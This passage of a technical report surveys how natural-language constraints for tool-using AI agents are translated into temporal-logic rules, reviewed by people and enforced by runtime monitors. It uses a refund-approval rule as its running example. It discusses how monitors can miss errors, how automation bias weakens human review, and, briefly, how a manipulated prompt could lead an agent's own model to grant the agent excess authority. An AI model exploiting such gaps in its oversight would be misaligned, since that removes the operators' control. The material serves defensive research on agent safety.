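Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but when a specification allowed losing plans, which is the more dangerous case to miss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer of refund formulas might likewise think of "approve, refund", see that the formula allows it, and accept the formula. Such a reviewer would accept ¬r W a, ¬r U a and the fresh-approval formula alike.

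People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred having the symbols spelled out in indented English, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing back-translation with human readers, but it is only a rough guide because the English followed the formula symbol by symbol. A fluent paraphrase might be clearer or might hide more. Amster and colleagues argue that a model that has just read a requirement expects the specification to match it. A person who wrote the constraint may well expect the same.

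A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples helps. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its routes satisfied the specification.

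Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The rise from 45% is weak evidence of progress, because guessing between two answers is right half the time. The exercise may have failed because seeing three winning routes does little to help reviewers find a losing one.

Both tasks were harder than reviewing a one-sentence constraint. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, and participants had to consider every possible plan on a map. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurately people would review a formula as short as ¬r W a.

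### Misreading short formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students from a university logic course and researchers who already knew LTL on formulas about as short as the refund examples. The table shows how often each group made errors.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
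| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judge whether a sequence satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only errors that Greenman and colleagues linked to a particular misconception. The questions also differed between tasks, so the comparison is rough. Reviewing a formula is most like explaining it in English, which even the researchers got wrong about one time in seven.

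Three misconceptions would affect the refund constraint:

- *Weak until.* People read U as W and forget that the second event must occur. About half of the 57 students did this, as did most of the 11 interviewed. They would probably approve ¬r U a.
- *Exclusive until.* People think that p U q requires p to become false when q becomes true. On that reading, ¬r U a demands a refund at the moment of approval.
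- *Implicit always.* People leave out G or imagine one that is missing. They might read r → F a as a rule about every refund, when it covers only a refund at the first step. Omitting G was the most common mistake in writing formulas.

Language models and people both confuse U with W, so a reviewer who reads the formula may miss the same errors that repeated sampling and back-translation miss.

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed this study's sequence judgments and found that people were better at recognizing sequences that satisfied a formula than ones that violated it. They had seen a stronger form of the same bias in their own research.

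### Judging events instead of formulas

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a later tool from the *Little Tricky Logic* group that spares people from reading formulas. PICK collects about four candidates from a language model or another source and computes examples on which they disagree. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it.

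Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, access-control policies and LTL, with 50 people in each condition. On four regular-expression problems, people who picked from a plain list were right 22 to 62% of the time, while those who judged examples were right 58 to 84% of the time. On three policy problems, the list group was right 40 to 46% of the time and the examples group 60 to 70%. Some of the gains were not statistically significant.

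One of the pattern problems had no correct candidate. Only 26% of people with the plain list noticed, compared with 66 to 70% of those who judged examples. This matters for temporal logic because a translator may not produce the correct formula in any of its samples.

In the LTL test, participants with no assumed knowledge of the logic judged sequences of colored lights without seeing any formulas, and they arrived at the correct formula in 56% of cases. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote a correct formula for the same three problems 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favors PICK because its users only had to select from a list that always contained the right answer. The improvement was clear on only one of the problems.

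The other 44% of cases include both those that ended with a wrong formula and those where the user rejected every candidate. In the policy test, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate as people who saw the plain list. A system can treat such a rejection as another abstention, which is safer than enforcing a formula that is almost right.

PICK's examples may have helped more than the hand-drawn routes in the study by Hurley and colleagues because a program chose them. People tend to think of cases that fit what they already believe, while PICK looks for cases on which the candidates give different answers.

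### Computing a separating sequence

A program can find the shortest sequence that separates two formulas by running their monitors side by side. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use automata in this way for LTL on finite sequences. The search has four steps:

1. Compile each formula into a finite automaton.
2. Pair the two starting states.
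3. From each pair, follow every possible event, trying shorter sequences first.
4. Stop at the first pair in which one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

With one event per step, the monitors for ¬r W a and the fresh-approval formula both have the states "waiting", "approved" and "violated". The difference is that a refund sends the fresh-approval monitor from "approved" back to "waiting".

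| Events so far | ¬r W a | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| none | waiting | waiting |
| approve | approved | approved |
| approve, refund | approved | waiting |
| approve, refund, refund | approved | violated |

No shorter sequence satisfies one formula and violates the other. An immediate refund, for instance, violates both. The program can now prompt the user with "A manager approves once, and the agent then issues two refunds. Is that allowed?" If the search runs out of new pairs without finding a disagreement, the formulas are equivalent. Here it can visit at most nine pairs, so it ends quickly.

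With more than two candidates, the choice of sequence affects how many questions the user must answer. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, point out that an earlier tool, which compared candidates two at a time, could need n − 1 questions for n candidates. Their own system, ARTEMIS, looks for the sequence t that maximizes

min(candidates that allow t, candidates that forbid t),

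so that either answer removes as many candidates as possible, ideally half.

For the four refund formulas, the best first question is whether two refunds may follow a single approval. If the user says yes, only ¬r W a and ¬r U a remain, and asking about a session in which nothing happens separates them. If the user says no, the fresh-approval formula and G(r → F a) remain, and asking about "refund, approve" separates them. Two questions are always enough, while comparing the formulas in pairs could take three.

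ARTEMIS also keeps each question simple by splitting a requirement into phrases and asking about one phrase at a time, mentioning as few other variables as possible. In an aviation requirement, the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" had nine candidate readings, and three questions were enough to identify the right one.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements, some with hundreds of candidates. It needed at most 11 sequences per requirement, while the earlier tool needed up to 93. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer on average. The sequences averaged about three steps and three variables.

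### Wrong answers and missing candidates

In that test, a program, not a person, answered each question from an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. If a person answered instead, a single mistake could eliminate the correct formula. If a person answers 5% of questions wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 10% over two questions and 43% over eleven. PICK's rule of two votes protects against one wrong answer but requires more questions.

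Asking reviewers questions also cannot identify an acceptable formula if none is among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model wrote no acceptable formula in up to 1,000 attempts, so Mendoza and colleagues added expert-written ones to the candidates. An operator with a new constraint has no expert-written formulas to add.

Roy and Huang avoid this problem by considering every formula up to a chosen size, sometimes more than five million. One of their examples resembles the fresh-approval rule, since it requires a delivery after each pickup and before the next one. A simulated user had to label 20 sequences to identify that formula, or 16 after also giving a hint in English. Across 36 target formulas, the method needed ten initial labels and about six more on average when it could use any sequence of events. Labeling 16 sequences may be reasonable for a constraint on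 wire transfers, but few people would do it for every business rule.

It takes less work to create rival formulas from known confusions, which Prasad and colleagues suggest as one source of candidates. If a translator returns ¬r U a in all ten samples, the samples contain no second formula to compare it with. A program can still replace U with W and ask whether a session with no refund and no approval is acceptable. This takes only one question, so an operator could ask it about accepted formulas too. The question would reveal that r refers to the wrong tool call only if it showed the actual calls instead of the word "refund".

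### How many wrong formulas pass review

The STL results from Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 would mistranslate about 469 of 1,000 constraints. With a 10% budget for joint risk, the system would accept 347 formulas, up to 100 of them wrong, and send the other 653 to review. At least 369 of those 653 would be wrong.

If reviewers miss 30% of the wrong formulas they see, about 111 more go into force, bringing the total to 211 per 1,000 constraints. That is more than twice the budget the calibration guaranteed. The next table shows how the total depends on the miss rate, and what would happen if people reviewed every formula.

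| Wrong formulas that reviewers miss | Wrong formulas in force, 653 reviewed | Wrong formulas in force, all 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 137 | 47 |
| 20% | 174 | 94 |
| 30% | 211 | 141 |
| 50% | 285 | 235 |

Calibration limits only the errors that the system accepts without review. If reviewers miss one wrong formula in ten, an operator would have to lower the limit on those errors to about 5.9% to keep total errors at 10%. If reviewers miss more than about 21% of wrong formulas, total errors stay above 10% even when they review every formula.

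Selection makes review more efficient. At a 30% miss rate, reviewers find one error for every 2.5 withheld formulas they read, but would find only one for every five accepted formulas. The larger workload could cancel the benefit of reading the accepted formulas too. If reading all 1,000 formulas raised the miss rate from 30% to 45%, the total would again be 211.

Reviewers can also replace correct formulas with wrong ones. Up to 284 of the withheld formulas are correct, and if reviewers made this mistake on 10% of them, up to 28 more wrong formulas would go into force.

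These estimates use one miss rate for all errors, and no study has measured that rate for withheld translations. The rate probably varies a lot with the type of error. A reviewer should easily notice a missing condition but may never notice a U that should be a W.

### Flags and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Prasad and colleagues expect it to turn review into "meaningless confirmation" when people judge complex formulas, and they compare this with how people respond to security and medical alerts. None of the experiments described here tested whether a warning makes people read a formula more carefully, or whether its absence makes them careless. Siu and colleagues note that their participants did not know how often specifications were wrong, whereas people who use a real system form an expectation of how often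 errors occur.

Flags could make reviewers more careful when most flagged formulas are wrong, as in the STL example, where at least 57% of withheld formulas were wrong. With a better translator, most flags are false alarms. Suppose a frontier model gets 35 of 1,000 constraints wrong, and a rule with a 1% error budget accepts 10 of those errors and withholds 200 formulas for review. Only 25 of the 200 are wrong, so a reviewer sees seven correct formulas for each wrong one and may start approving them by habit. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors, 10 more wrong formulas are put into use, for a total of 20.

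The effect on unflagged formulas may be larger. Suppose that before the system existed, someone checked all 1,000 STL formulas and missed 30% of the errors, which left 141 wrong formulas in force. With flags, people check only the 653 withheld formulas, which is about a third less to read, but the 100 errors among the accepted formulas get no review. If the flags cut the miss rate to 20%, 174 wrong formulas remain. The miss rate would have to fall to about 11% to leave no more errors than before.

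An operator can measure these effects by planting translations known to be wrong in both the flagged and unflagged queues, then removing them before enforcement. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted formulas, the true miss rate for such formulas is probably between 19% and 44%.

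## What an agent enforces while a constraint is in doubt

A reviewer may take hours or days to settle a withheld formula, and the agent often has to keep working in the meantime. Published monitors offer little help here because they treat every loaded formula as correct.

### Monitors that take the formula as given

When an action breaks a formula, ContrAgent blocks the call, redirects it to a safer alternative or passes it to a person, depending on the response attached to that formula. None of these responses is triggered by doubt about the formula itself. A language model drafts each formula with placeholders, and a fixed program replaces them with tests from a set vocabulary, such as whether the agent called a certain tool. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues do not compute a confidence score at any of these steps. If an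 operator withholds a formula, ContrAgent enforces only the remaining ones and lets through every call they allow.

With reviewed formulas, the monitor rarely blocks permitted actions. Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service procedures in seven domains. The agent correctly left 98% of forbidden tasks undone, up from 32%, while its success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98%, but it cut success on permitted tasks to 24%.

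*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the agent is still choosing its next call. Its rules use words such as Before, so the refund constraint requires an approval before every refund. A rule can also compare the details of two calls, for example to require that the approval and refund are for the same order. A solver checks whether the session could still end in compliance if the proposed call were added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error instead of making a call.

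A confusion like the one between U and W can also occur in this language. Seq(approve, refund) looks similar to the Before rule, but it requires a refund to follow an approval at some point in the session. If a translator wrote Seq, the agent would have to pay a refund in every session. Seq also would not block an unapproved refund, because an approval followed by a refund could still come later.

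Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for their main tests by hand. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from a retailer's policy, and Agent-C enforced them without a confidence check. With either set of rules, a small agent followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of tasks. Full compliance is automatic if the test judges it by the same rules Agent-C enforces, so the equal completion rate is better evidence. It suggests that the generated rules were not much too strict, but some could still have been too weak.

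### Policies generated from instructions

Several systems generate an agent's policy directly from its instructions. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model write rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A program then looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether the rules match the instructions. The first model revises the rules until they pass. The researchers do not calibrate the second model's verdicts against known errors. Cedar keeps no record of earlier actions, so they leave constraints on the order of actions to future work.

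One study replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent against a policy of 88 rules, 23 of which an earlier study had coded by hand. On ordinary tasks, the generated policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the most active rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The test measured how much of the policy the rules covered, so it can't distinguish correct blocks from those caused by mistranslated rules.

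Other systems have similar gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing approaches typically leave the translation to a model call that nobody validates. In *QuadSentinel* (2025), expert review before deployment is optional. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a check on recorded runs and back-translation by a model that has not seen the original, but it does not compare the result with an independent human specification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that when the agent's own model writes the policy, a manipulated prompt could give the agent more authority than anyone intended.

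Amazon sells a commercial version, called Policy in AgentCore. According to AWS, it turns English into candidate Cedar rules and searches them for ones that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Its strictest mode rejects a policy with any such finding, and another mode ignores the findings. AWS still tells policy authors to verify that the rules match their requirements. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, also from AWS, describes a newer language that adds constraints on the order of tool calls.

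Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply their confidence threshold only to the chatbot's text. When a translation is ambiguous, AWS recommends asking the user to clarify. The policy rules get a separate fidelity report, which scores how fully and accurately they represent the source document.

### Blocking, logging and asking

When an operator withholds a formula, the monitor can block the affected actions, allow and log them, or hold each one for a person's approval. The best choice depends mostly on whether a mistake can be undone and how much harm a delay would do.

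Suppose 5% of the refunds an agent proposes would break the constraint. Asking a manager costs $1, and the manager approves a fifth of the refunds that break it. The table gives the expected cost per proposed refund.

| Situation | Block | Pass and log | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake costs $10, a delay costs $2 | $1.90 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| A mistake is permanent and costs $400, a delay costs $2 | $1.90 | $20.00 | $5.00 |
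| A mistake is permanent and costs $400, a delay costs $50 | $47.50 | $20.00 | $5.00 |

Blocking a refund has an average cost of 0.95 times the cost of a delay, because 95% of the refunds are legitimate. Logging averages 0.05 times the cost of a mistake. Asking averages $1 plus 0.01 times the cost of a mistake, because 1% of all refunds break the constraint and are still approved.

Logging suits changes that someone can reverse, such as an edit to a customer's address, as long as somebody reads the log in time. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which AWS recommends for testing. ContrAgent can replay recorded sessions, so once the formula is settled, an operator could run it over the log to find past violations. Finding them afterwards is little use if the action was an email or a payment that nobody can take back.

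Asking a person works best for rare, permanent and urgent actions. Frequent questions take a lot of time and may lead people to approve by habit. However, each answer is evidence about which formula is right. If a manager refuses a second refund after a single approval, ¬r W a is probably too weak, because it allows any number of refunds after the first approval.

To block actions, the operator must know which ones the constraint concerns. The withheld formula may not identify them correctly, because one of its propositions may stand for the wrong tool, so it is safer to block every tool that any candidate formula restricts. If the constraint is a duty, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, blocking the required action can itself violate the constraint, so the monitor should block the refund and allow the confirmation.

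If the operator chooses no fallback, the system's default applies. AgentCore allows an action only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Withholding the only rule that permits refunds therefore blocks all refunds. Withholding a rule that forbids unapproved refunds may let them through, because another rule may still permit them.

### Enforcing the whole prediction set

A monitor can also enforce every formula in a conformal prediction set until a person has chosen one. Let C be the set and φ* the formula the company meant. The monitor blocks any call that would permanently violate at least one formula in C. If φ* is in C, no call that permanently violates φ* can pass. Such a call can therefore pass only when C omits φ*, so

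P(a violation of φ* passes) ≤ P(φ* is not in C) ≤ α.

Like coverage, this probability is an average over constraints, not over actions. With 20 constraints and α = 5%, an operator should expect up to one set that omits the intended formula, and the monitor built from that set could fail in every session. The guarantee also requires each proposition to represent the right tool call. Like coverage, it falls short when the translator never samples the intended formula. An empty set blocks nothing, so the agent needs one of the simple fallbacks in that case.

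The protection goes further than the bound because C only needs to contain a formula at least as strong as φ*. For example, if the company meant ¬r W a and C contains only ¬r U a, the monitor still blocks every unapproved refund.

Here is what the monitor would do with several sets of refund candidates, assuming one event per step:

| Formulas enforced | Refunds blocked | Duties by the end of the session |
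|---|---|---|
| ¬r W a and ¬r U a | any before the first approval | get an approval, even if there is no refund |
| ¬r W a and fresh approval | any without its own approval | none |
| ¬r W a and G(r → F a) | any before the first approval | get an approval after the last refund |
| all four | any without its own approval | get an approval, after the last refund if there is one |

If the company meant ¬r W a, the fresh-approval formula is the only addition that holds up legitimate refunds.

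A monitor can't enforce the duties in the last column by blocking. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) uses a standard distinction that explains why. A finite sequence can always expose a violation of a "safe" formula, and it can always confirm that a "co-safe" formula holds. The formula ¬r U a is equivalent to (¬r W a) ∧ F a, where the first part is safe and the second is co-safe. Blocking enforces only ¬r W a, which leaves F a to reminders at the end of the session. The guarantee above therefore covers only what φ* forbids, not what it requires to happen.

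Candidates can also contradict each other. Suppose a set contains G(r → F a) and the reversed formula G(a → F r), which requires a refund after every approval. No finite session with a refund or an approval can satisfy both, because whichever event comes last requires the other to follow it. A session with neither event satisfies both, so a simple test for contradictions would miss the conflict. If the set also contains ¬r U a, which requires an approval, no session can satisfy all three.

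ContrAgent tests whether all its formulas can hold together and lists the smallest groups that conflict, so it could detect the contradiction among these three. It would not detect a problem with the first two alone, and its reminders could then do real harm. After a refund, it would remind the agent that an approval is due, and after the approval, that another refund is due. A cautious operator would enforce every prohibition found in any candidate, but only the duties found in all of them.

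Shah and colleagues study softer ways for a robot to act on several formulas with known probabilities. The robot can follow the most likely formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, or weight each formula by its probability. It can also weight only the most likely formulas, up to a chosen total probability. Suppose ¬r W a has probability 0.7 and the fresh-approval formula has probability 0.3. With weights, a second refund under the same approval scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while getting a new approval first scores 1. The robot would prefer to get a new approval, but it might issue the refund without one if the plan offered no way to get it. These methods suit goals, such as setting a table, better than prohibitions.

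### When the less likely formula is the better choice

A similar choice arises when a monitor must enforce a single formula, and the most likely formula is not always the best one. Suppose 100 customers a month are due a second refund after one approval. An unnecessary extra approval costs $2, and a refund without a required approval costs $50 on average. With the same probabilities as before, enforcing ¬r W a has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 × $50, or $1,500 a month. Enforcing the fresh-approval formula has an expected cost of 0.7 × 100 × $2, or $140 a month, and it has the lower expected cost whenever its probability is above about 4%.

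A majority vote ignores this asymmetry, but always taking the strongest candidate would also be a mistake, because a translator might write G ¬r, which forbids all refunds. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that overly strict policies lead developers to turn the protection off. The monitor needs a formula exactly as strong as the constraint requires.

### Entailment graphs

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose a way to find such a formula. One formula entails another if every case that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, which makes the first at least as strong. An entailment graph orders the candidates by strength, and the method searches it as follows:

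1. A language model writes several candidates. A solver merges equivalent ones and draws an arrow from each formula u to every weaker formula v that it entails.
2. The search starts from the strongest candidates that satisfy the constraint in every case they allow.
3. For each arrow from a current formula u, the solver computes v ∧ ¬u, which describes the extra cases that v would admit.
4. A language model judges whether all these extra cases still satisfy the English constraint. If so, the search moves to v. Otherwise, it does not take that arrow.
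5. When no move is left, the search returns the weakest formulas it has reached. They are the ones to enforce.

A second search runs upward from the weakest candidates and finds the strongest formulas that the constraint guarantees. A case is undecided if the upward result allows it and the downward result forbids it. The method reports the undecided cases as a formula.

In the refund example, ¬r U a and the fresh-approval formula both entail ¬r W a, while G(r → F a) neither entails nor is entailed by any of the other three. The only sessions that ¬r W a allows and ¬r U a forbids are those with no refund and no approval, which clearly comply. Compared with the fresh-approval formula, ¬r W a also allows sessions in which a later refund has no approval of its own. These comply too on the literal reading, so the downward and upward searches both end at ¬r W a.

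If the language model is unsure about the later refunds, it should reject that move. It should also reject ¬r U a as a starting point, because that formula allows the same sessions. The downward search then stops at the fresh-approval formula, and the upward search still ends at ¬r W a. The undecided region is (¬r W a) ∧ ¬(fresh approval), which contains exactly the sessions in which an approval precedes the first refund but some later refund lacks its own approval.

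While the constraint is under review, a monitor could use this result to block any refund that violates ¬r W a, allow any that satisfies the fresh-approval formula, and ask a manager about the rest. Acar and Goldweber did not test this, but it would require far fewer questions than asking before every refund.

#### What safety depends on

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the language model never accepts a move it should reject, the resulting formula is safe to enforce, whatever the candidates. A wrong rejection only leaves the formula stricter than necessary. In their implementation, the model judges each move several times, and the search proceeds only if a majority of the answers are yes.

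The method was tested on 64 safety properties for cloud configurations. For 44 of these, all candidate formulas were equivalent, so no selection was needed. For each of the other 20, an expert deployed configurations that complied with the property and others that violated it, then judged the selected formula.

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Stricter than needed | Too weak | Rejects every candidate |
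|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Universal self-consistency, in which a language model sees all the candidates and picks the most consistent one, was unsafe in 10% of cases. Majority vote was unsafe in 25% and the entailment graph in none. With only 20 cases, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, and the difference between the entailment graph and universal self-consistency could easily be chance. The last row is more informative because it shows the same model judging whether each complete candidate satisfies the property. The model was much better at judging small differences between formulas than complete formulas.

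One property required logging for all methods of a web interface. Four of ten candidates accepted an interface with no methods, and three required at least one method. Majority vote chose the weaker version, but AWS treats an interface with no logging configured as a violation. The graph selected the stronger version and reported "no methods" as the undecided region. The refund constraint has a similar empty case, but there the weaker formula, ¬r W a, correctly allows it.

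A larger test covered 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original properties. A language model flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three, the model had wrongly accepted a move, and the selected formula was too weak. There could be more such errors, because nobody inspected the other 139 selections.

In the remaining ten, no candidate was strong enough. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions, but their program did not abstain by itself, because it skips the check in step 2 and treats all the strongest candidates as acceptable. Without the manual correction, at least 13 of the 152 selections (8.6%) would have been too weak. For the refund constraint, the same shortcut would let the search start from G(r → F a), which allows a refund before its approval. If all candidates are the same wrong formula, the program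 returns it unchecked.

Safety therefore depends on the language model's local judgments. In the 20-case test, a solver could check 23 of the 30 moves the model had accepted, and 22 of those were correct. The one incorrect move did not affect any selected formula. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the moves and flagged suspect selections, so one misreading of a sentence could affect all three steps.

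All these tests used first-order logic, with no temporal operators. For LTL, a tool such as Spot could order the candidates and produce an example sequence for each move, but the language model would have to judge sequences of events instead of single configurations. The stronger formula is also less reliably the safer one when it governs an agent's actions. For instance, ¬r U a is stronger than ¬r W a only because it also requires a to happen eventually, and other strong formulas could oblige an agent to pay someone. A temporal version should therefore rank candidates by what they forbid and have a person confirm any duties they add.
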